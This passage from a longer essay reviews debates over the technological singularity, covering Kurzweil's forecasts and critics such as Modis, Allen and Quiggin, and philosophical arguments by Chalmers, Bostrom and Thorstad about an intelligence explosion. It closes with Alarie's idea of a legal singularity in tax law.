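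Recency bias cannot explain everything on the chart. A few decades make no difference to events billions of years old, and Kurzweil is right that fifty thousand years ago, people's tools barely changed in a millennium. The chart is decent evidence that technology now changes much faster than in prehistory, but it is poor evidence for any particular date for the singularity.

### How an S-curve passes for an exponential

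Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially. In a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room left below a ceiling. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exactly exponential. The table uses the exponential 100·e^(0.1(t−50)) and the S-curve 100/(1 + e^(−0.1(t−50))), which has a ceiling of 100, both from *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012).

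| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| 20 | 4.98 | 4.74 |
| 30 | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| 40 | 36.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 70 | 739 | 88 |
| 100 | 14,841 | 99 |

In year 20, someone whose measurements are accurate to within 5 per cent cannot tell whether the data follow the exponential or the S-curve. By year 100, the exponential is 150 times as high as the S-curve. Choosing the S-curve does not settle the forecast either, because early data do not show where the ceiling is. An S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of 10,000 would stand at 99 in year 50, almost on the exponential.

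Kurzweil agreed that the overall exponential must flatten eventually, but only long after the singularity. He expected successive new technologies to sustain growth until then. Modis replied that a chain of small S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling.

Modis then tried to estimate the ceiling from the "knee", the moment when growth starts to look explosive. In his 2006 review he estimated that world population was at 8 to 28 per cent of its final level at its knee, American oil production at 10 per cent and Moore's law at 3 per cent. He concluded that a trend can grow less than 100-fold after its knee. If computing reaches its knee in 2045, supercomputers will never exceed 10^25 operations per second, whereas Kurzweil expected 10^50 and beyond. But Modis had himself objected that an exponential has no real knee, and to calculate his figure for Moore's law he had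 to assume the ceiling he was trying to find.

Modis's forecasts also did badly. In 2012 he expected three more generations of chips to multiply the number of transistors by less than eight. Intel's Poulson processor, the latest in his series, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about thirty times as many. He thought internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population. Outside America and the European Union, he expected it to level off at 33 per cent within ten years, though he allowed for later growth in Africa, China and India. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online. He also expected American economic growth to slow progressively from 2013, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that growth stayed on trend.

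Modis did better on milestones. Extending the exponential version of the chart, he calculated that 2025 alone should bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and it didn't. His later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, adds that the exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. However, Modis is judging his own forecasts, and someone who counted the smartphone and deep learning as milestones would score the same years differently.

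### Hardware, software and the brain

Kurzweil called adequate hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for machine intelligence. He expected the software to come mainly from studying the human brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out how each region operates, and copy the principles. By about 2030, he predicted, robots the size of blood cells would be scanning living brains from inside.

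Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this plan in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves expected science to slow down instead, because each step further into a natural system requires more specialised knowledge, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Better scanners produce exponentially more data, but theories don't develop at the same rate.

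Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the design of the brain has to fit into the human genome, which holds about a billion bytes. He estimated that only about a hundred million bytes remain after removing the repetition, which is about the size of a word processor. He concluded that a brain region with billions of connections must repeat a few simple patterns many times, and that researchers need to discover only those patterns.

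This limits the amount of design information, but even a small amount can be hard to find, just as a short text in an unknown script can go undeciphered for centuries. The genome also works only inside a growing body, and Kurzweil himself estimates in his essay that experience makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design.

Allen and Greaves have been closer to the truth than Kurzweil on neuroscience. In 2005 Kurzweil expected a detailed understanding of every region of the human brain within two decades. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. But the slow progress in neuroscience mattered less for AI than either side had supposed, because engineers built AI by training large neural networks on text without first understanding the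 brain.

### Cheaper computing and economic change

The Australian economist John Quiggin raised a different objection in his review of Kurzweil's book, first published as *Singularity draft review* (2005). He took Moore's law seriously but thought the rest of the argument was weak. Outside computing and communications, he wrote, change had become very slow. Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and a haircut took as long as it had a century before. He reprinted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thought it anticipated the current debate about AI and growth.

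A thousandfold fall in the cost of computing could have one of two effects. Computers might do much the same jobs as now for almost nothing. They would then shrink as a share of the economy, and growth elsewhere would continue at its old, slow rate. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would start improving as fast as computing does. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990. A few years of growth like that across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts useless, even if it fell short of a singularity.

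Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price halves and people buy twice as much, the elasticity is one and total spending stays the same. If they buy three times as much, spending rises by half and computing takes a growing share of the economy. If they buy only 50 percent more, spending falls by a quarter. Quiggin called this a knife-edge because the economy carries on as before only if the elasticity stays very close to one. He judged that it was slightly above one.

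The economist J. W. Mason argued in a comment on the 2012 reprint that the official figures would show an elasticity near one whatever happened. When a computer doubles in speed, statisticians count it as two computers, so the same improvement is recorded as both a fall in price and a matching rise in quantity. Between 2001 and 2011, the recorded quantity of computers in the United States rose by 133 per cent, while their total value in dollars rose by 3 per cent. Mason took this as evidence that computing becomes almost free and changes little else.

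Quiggin also suggested why enormous gains in computing might produce modest gains in results. Many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement in accuracy multiplies the computation needed. If every extra day of reliable forecast needed ten times the computing power, a thousandfold increase would add three days. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce linear progress. Kurzweil's curves measure calculations per dollar, so they cannot show whether intelligence follows this pattern.

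The economic record since 2005 fits Quiggin better than Kurzweil. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, American growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

In a further reprint, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin applies the test to AI. If superintelligent agents emerge, he writes, AI will grow to take over the economy. Otherwise it will transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave many others largely unchanged, and most of the money invested in data centres will be lost. He finds this second outcome "a bit more plausible" at present but says nobody can be sure. His test covers only economic change, and machines could surpass human understanding without changing how long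 services such as haircuts take.

### Kurzweil's dates against events

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil graded his own forecasts for 2009 and gave himself 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, twice asked volunteers to judge forecasts from the 1999 book. They rated fewer than half of those for 2009 as true or mostly true. The forecasts for 2019 did worse, and the volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false. Like Kurzweil, the volunteers had to interpret vague sentences, but they had no reputation at stake.

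Kurzweil has had some impressive successes. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He foresaw the growth of the internet from its early doubling, and expected small wireless devices to become part of everyday life. In 2001 he wrote that in the second decade of the century computers would read and model what they had read, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. That fairly describes how companies came to train language models, and his date was at most a few years early.

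Kurzweil's hardware forecasts were too early. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010. The American supercomputer Sequoia did so in 2012, only two years late. He also expected $1,000 to buy that capacity around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which cost roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars that year, performed about 8 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision, or about 1/240 of the target. In the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use, which is the fairer comparison, it reached about 1/30.

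Forecasts that involved biology or new materials have mostly failed. Nanotube circuits have not replaced flat silicon, and no robots travel through human capillaries. Kurzweil expected that during the 2020s nanotechnology would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Three years remain, but nothing close to it exists. *Halfway to the Singularity* judges that he predicts the direction of change well but is weaker on how readily society adopts an invention, and that he is less accurate the further ahead he looks, since few trends keep their pace for twenty years.

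Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by conversing well enough that judges take it for a person. He bet $20,000 on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and many AI researchers and neuroscientists objected that his timetable was highly unrealistic, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Those critics now look too pessimistic. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a program at once. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character, as the human 73 per cent of the time. The bet requires two-hour interviews, so it is still open, but Kurzweil may well win it. He has also said that by 2029 AI will do everything any human can do, which is a much harder standard.

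Kurzweil took the 2045 date directly from his computing curve. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all human brains combined. A trillion dollars of computing would then have a billion times humanity's capacity. The RTX 4090's low-precision speed would have to double about 37 times to reach 10^26 calculations per second. At the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, this would take some ninety years, until about 2115. Extending their trend is no more reliable than extending Kurzweil's, but the result shows how much the 2045 date depends on a doubling time that has not held.

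### Vinge's window, surveys and forecasting platforms

Good's guess that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive in the twentieth century was wrong. It had still not arrived when Vinge's window opened in 2005, and that window has four years left. Few people think the event has already happened, though Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed because AI cannot yet learn as it runs or make itself smarter. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a debate in San Francisco about whether such self-improvement is near, which suggests that most of those involved still place it in the future.

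In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied how people arrive at such dates. They used 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the forecast. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and the forecasts that had already failed looked like the ones still pending. A date twenty years away is near enough to interest people and far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Quiggin jokes in the subtitle of his October reprint that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is twenty years in the future.

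Surveys of researchers have larger samples but similar weaknesses. In the autumn of 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in their 2022 survey. When they asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same condition, so the gap of almost seventy years means these experts do not have a settled view.

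Forecasting platforms, which reward accuracy, have moved in the same direction. On Metaculus, the typical forecast for a general AI system fell from about fifty years away in 2020 to less than ten by early 2025. Small groups of specialists have moved their forecasts both earlier and later. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had AI overtaking people in 2027, but one of its creators later postponed the date. The critic Gary Marcus, who called the scenario "a work of fiction" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, welcomed the change. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the scenario's publishers, the AI Futures Project, had returned to forecasting an intelligence explosion starting in 2027, citing recent progress in automating AI research.

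Forecasters have also been too cautious. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The long history of premature forecasts is therefore a reason to distrust any confident date, including a distant one.

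### When the date is right and the reason is wrong

At a 2003 conference on the future of life, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years people would take drugs that let them eat freely without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years, and expected the drugs to block a gene in fat cells. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. Kurzweil's forecast was several years early but much closer than Watson's. This gives some support to his belief that medicine was moving faster than Watson thought, but not to his account of how the drugs would work, because semaglutide reduces appetite.

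A successful forecast supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories made the outcome less likely. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would win his 2029 bet because computing would become cheap enough and researchers would have reverse-engineered the brain. A win would support the first reason, because today's language models need computation on a scale that would have been unaffordable in 2001, even though companies have made up for slower hardware progress by spending far more. It would not support the second, because engineers built these models without reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil's chess forecast was a clearer success, because Deep Blue won largely by searching huge numbers of positions, as his emphasis on computing power implied.

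Superhuman AI in 2029 would likewise fall within Vinge's window, but people who expect such machines to improve themselves explosively and people who expect them to level off could both have predicted it. Missed dates are equally hard to interpret. Good was wrong about the twentieth century because nobody built the machine he described, so his claim about what it would do next was never tested.

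## Philosophers test the intelligence explosion, 2010 to 2024

Academic philosophers mostly ignored Good's argument for decades. David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, thought this was a shame. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he restated the argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

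### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has four steps, each of which holds only "absent defeaters":

1. Human-level AI will exist before long.
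2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion allows for a very late arrival. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard him present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three levels. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison with humans and mice, and it gives no way to measure the distances between levels.

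Chalmers supported the first premise mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. If the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it. John Searle and other philosophers had argued that such a simulation might have no mind. Chalmers avoided this objection by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

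Chalmers also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate design should be able to do so faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that intelligence might evolve only through extraordinary luck. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was easy. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers agreed that the evolutionary argument should have only a secondary role.

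The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, meaning a method of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't give parents more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since copying an ordinary brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expected programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible.

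The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that the second premise needs only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it, and that more intelligent systems could then invent new methods. This premise now looks fairly secure, because today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which engineers have improved many times.

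### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a premise about returns that Good had left out. Chalmers called it the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the successor can do the same. After 49 such generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold.

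The thesis therefore does not have to hold forever. Chalmers allowed that it might hold only for a limited number of generations and for one type of machine. The thesis does not set a timetable, because 49 generations could take a year or a thousand years. To justify "soon after", he separately assumed that these machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody with the same form as Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the human brain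 limits how far the process can go. A defender of Good therefore needs evidence that designing AI is different.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a related objection, which Roman Yampolskiy quotes in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). Walsh argued that believers in the singularity confuse being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at that task. Chalmers had partly answered this by restating his argument without the concept of intelligence. The restated argument needs only some ability, such as programming skill, that grows when its possessor uses it to build successors. But an explosion in programming skill matters only if other abilities rise with it, and Chalmers accepted that whether they would was an open question. He thought it more plausible that scientific ability would rise than that the capacity to be happy would.

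His evidence for the thesis itself was thin. He observed that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human had produced the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one example from the earliest days of computing cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He added that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. It is also unclear why the difference between Turing and an average person should count as small.

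Chalmers knew that this was the weakest part of his case. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to his paper. He counted about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged with his premises in detail. None concentrated on the proportionality thesis, although he thought the whole argument might largely depend on it.

### What "absent defeaters" concedes

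Chalmers defined a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have. If he had counted anything that would prevent a singularity, his conclusion would have been nearly empty. He divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances, such as disasters or resource shortages, and failures of motivation. People might lose interest in building AI+ or use law, money or military force to prevent it. The machines might also decline to build successors, because people designed them that way or because they saw that successors would not be in their interests.

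Chalmers thought that failures of motivation were the most likely defeaters. His conclusion is therefore weaker than inevitability in the strongest sense, since someone who expects a permanent worldwide ban on AI research could accept all his premises. Chalmers doubted that prevention would work indefinitely, but he offered little evidence beyond an informed guess about one government's behaviour. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent the development of such AI, they agreed that it would not, for fear that a foreign power would develop it first.

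He did describe one situation in which a singularity might become inevitable. If the first AI+ strongly wanted to create more intelligent successors, it might be impossible to stop. But if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to stop it.

The concept of a defeater is also imprecise. Chalmers acknowledged that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater, which stops machines from using a capacity they have, or as a sign that they never had the capacity. If every shortage counts as a defeater, running out of energy or chips would stop an intelligence explosion without contradicting his conclusion. This makes the conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a forecast.

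### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more concerned with speed. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, adjusted for the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The rate of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.

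Once a machine does most of its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and hyperbolic if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. In Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

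Bostrom expected design effort to rise in two stages. People would invest heavily in a promising project, and then the machine would pass what he called the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, he thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably be fast (minutes, hours or days) or moderate (months or years), though he did not exclude a slow one.

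He gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low:

- After the first successful brain emulation, engineers might find many easy improvements.
- A system could learn from much larger collections of text, such as the entire Library of Congress.
- It could run on more or faster hardware.
- A single software insight might be all that was missing.
- A system that became good enough at general reasoning could apply it to its own design.

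Thorstad accepted that the first three could bring real gains but saw no reason to think they would continue for long enough. He thought the last two only restated the hope of an intelligence explosion without giving evidence for it.

The hardware argument is strongest in the form of a "computing overhang", which Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom described in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). If the software is the hard part, computing power may be cheap and abundant by the time somebody writes it. People could then immediately run enough copies to outnumber humans. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that overhangs are one-off events and that developers had probably used them up. An overhang could cause a sudden jump, but it would not make each later improvement easier than the last.

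Bostrom appealed to Moore's law to support the idea of falling recalcitrance. He reasoned that if a system's capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the previous one, so the effort per unit of capacity halves each time. Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant. He cited research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that maintaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

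This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while research effort grew only eighteenfold. Effort per additional transistor therefore fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence rose as fast as the number of transistors, Bostrom's equation would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad's rebuttal therefore depends on his other objection, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware.

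### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad argues against the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until the machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He also accepts that AI research may have had periods of constant or rising returns. He does not say that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible, and he sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

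Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" in his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the abstract of the 2024 version. The later word fits his arguments better. They are reasons to doubt that growth will continue for long enough, but they don't justify his remark, elsewhere in the 2024 paper, that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

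He begins by arguing that sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth over many orders of magnitude is unusual, so a claim that it will happen starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. His example is world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

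In the discussion beneath *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, one commenter replied that accelerating growth would not be so unusual, because it would continue the hyperbolic growth that some analyses find in the world economy's long history. But that pattern depended partly on a growing population producing more ideas, and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Acceleration would resume only if AI could replace the missing growth in the number of researchers, so the burden of proof depends on how well AI can do research.

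### Harder ideas and more researchers

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that intelligent machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems, not the researchers.

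The best reply accepts this evidence but holds that research can still speed up, as long as the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 50 per cent more research than the last, but also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nine and the third just under seven. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. The commenter noted that in a blog post, though not in the paper, Thorstad had overlooked the accelerating case.

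This reply assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. Tom Davidson of Forethought and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend roughly that assumption in *Rebooting the singularity*. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that copies of one system share the same blind spots, so a company staffed entirely by copies of one brilliant engineer would be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini answered that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept less and less talented ones.

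The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava might increase output in proportion to their number, but expected each further copy to add less. The critic also doubted that five copies of a chatbot would come up with ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini's point is more convincing for work that divides into separate tasks, such as testing many small changes to a program, than for a search for one new idea. Neither side can determine by argument alone how much AI research is of each kind.

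Some research also lacks a clear test of success. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a machine can generate endless candidate improvements without being able to tell which are real. A game has rules that decide who won, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof. But in broad self-improvement, the method of judging results may also need to improve, and a machine that relies on its own judgment may count a change as progress only because it fits that judgment. The lack of a test would not stop improvement in areas with reliable outside tests, such as faster code, but it could keep an explosion there from spreading to other abilities.

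### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even with unlimited researchers, one slow step can hold back the whole process. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth can't be sped up at all. The whole algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. In AI research, the slow steps might include building factories, generating electricity and running experiments.

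Tenfold faster research would still be an enormous change, fitting a century's progress into ten years, but it would not support the strongest recent forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in "just a few years", which would require the slow steps to take up much less than a tenth of the original time. Thorstad's calculation assumes that the work keeps the same form, but a defender can reply that researchers would redesign it to avoid the slow steps, for example by running smaller experiments.

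The philosopher Toby Ord examined a similar limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He found that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, which is how long one full cycle of improvement takes, rapidly approaches zero. If every new system needs at least a month of training, growth of that kind is impossible, however large each improvement is. Very fast growth is still possible, so Ord's result counts against only the most extreme version of the hypothesis.

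Thorstad's objection from physical limits is weaker. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These facts explain why Moore's law is ending, but they do not show how far software can improve on existing chips. Physical limits must end growth eventually, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to bring the human brain close to those limits. He added that speed could partly make up for a limit on intelligence. A machine that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in years would far surpass people even if its ideas were no better than theirs.

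### More computation and more intelligence

Thorstad's last objection is that large increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at a roughly steady rate. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

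These results depend on the scale of measurement. Thompson and colleagues measured chess and Go performance in Elo points, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves steadily in Elo points but exponentially in its odds of winning. Chalmers had warned that any argument of this kind can succeed on one scale and fail on another. Thorstad fairly asks defenders to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially, but steady growth on a scale like Elo does not show that intelligence is growing slowly.

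Defenders can also avoid the problem by measuring research output instead of intelligence. If better software lets the same computers do ten times as much useful research, the feedback can continue whether or not the machines count as ten times more intelligent. Thorstad's objection then applies only if the extra research stops producing better software. However, a rapid increase in intellectual work may not show that the machines have become far more intelligent than people.

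### How much growth would be enough

Davidson and Kirk-Giannini distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for people concerned with AI safety. Similarly, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but argues that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do, quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

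Much of the disagreement is therefore about Thorstad's demand for sustained growth. A reader asked him why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. He answered that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but did not create a complete break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their future.

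The reader's standard is closer to the usual meaning of the technological singularity, which does not require machines to become thousands of times more intelligent than people. A short burst of growth could be enough if it began near the human level. Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against Bostrom's hyperbolic growth than against the more modest claim that people might lose control. But the modest claim supports fewer predictions, and Thorstad points out that its supporters must explain how machines that are only somewhat superhuman would gain control while people and rival machines have time to respond.

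### What remained to be measured

By 2024, philosophers had shown that Good's conclusion does not follow without a premise about returns, and that even with this premise it holds only if nothing stops the research. They had also shown that increasing difficulty does not by itself rule out acceleration. They had not shown whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

In 2013 Yudkowsky had already identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the main issue, and the later debate divided it into quantities that researchers could try to measure. One is how much more research each improvement in AI takes. Another is how much useful research extra AI labour produces when the computing power for experiments stays the same. Researchers also needed to know how much of the work resists speeding up, how short a generation can become, and whether skill at AI research brings other abilities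 with it. They could begin to study all of these in AI companies before any machine surpassed its designers.

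## The legal singularity proposed, 2016 to 2023

Alarie argued for a legal singularity in 2016, when researchers were just starting to predict court decisions with machine learning, and he used tax law as his example. He had to assume that people are unsure what the law requires mainly because they lack data and good ways of learning from it. His argument does not rely on machines that design better machines, so the dispute about returns to AI research has little bearing on it.

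Alarie took the title "The Path of the Law" from an 1897 article by Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court. Holmes wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Aidid and Alarie quoted this line in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* to show that lawyers have long wanted to make predictions. Holmes also expected the future of legal study to belong to "the man of statistics and the master of economics", and Alarie thought that this future was arriving. He argued in University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity* that machine learning will greatly affect legal practice, because law is ultimately about prediction and machine learning is a fast-improving technology for making predictions. His argument is a good reason to expect change, but it doesn't show that legal uncertainty will disappear.

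### From standards to complete law

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, specifies what the law requires before people act. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves a court to work out afterwards what the law required. Rules are easier to know but often fit the circumstances badly, since the same limit applies on an empty road and in fog. Standards can fit better, but drivers may learn what they require only in court.

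The economic substance doctrine in American tax law is a standard that lets courts refuse a tax benefit when a transaction meets every technical requirement but achieves only a tax saving. Under the statute, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a "substantial purpose" apart from tax. Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, and a taxpayer who guesses wrong can lose the benefit and pay a penalty of 20 per cent of it.

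In Alarie's first stage, people can use software to find out in advance how such standards apply. His article on the doctrine gives the example of a taxpayer named Johnson, who had leased photographic plates for printing stamps. The promoters valued the plates at over $280,000, but they brought in $14 in two years, and Johnson claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and tax credits. Alarie entered the facts into his system, which predicted with 92 per cent confidence that the lease had no economic substance, as the court had held. When he changed the facts so that the stamps could have made a profit, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Someone planning a similar deal could run the same test before signing.

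In the second stage, lawmakers would specify tax law in much more detail. Alarie suggested that standards might evolve into "a series of rules for any given situation". His own results show that this series would be very long. Unnecessary transaction costs moved the prediction by 12 per cent on average, but by 5 to 20 per cent depending on the other facts, so no rule could give them one fixed weight. A later version of the model used 25 factors. If each had only two possible values, they would combine in more than 33 million ways, and Blue J had 250 past cases to learn from. Most of the rules would therefore be the model's estimates for situations that no court had considered.

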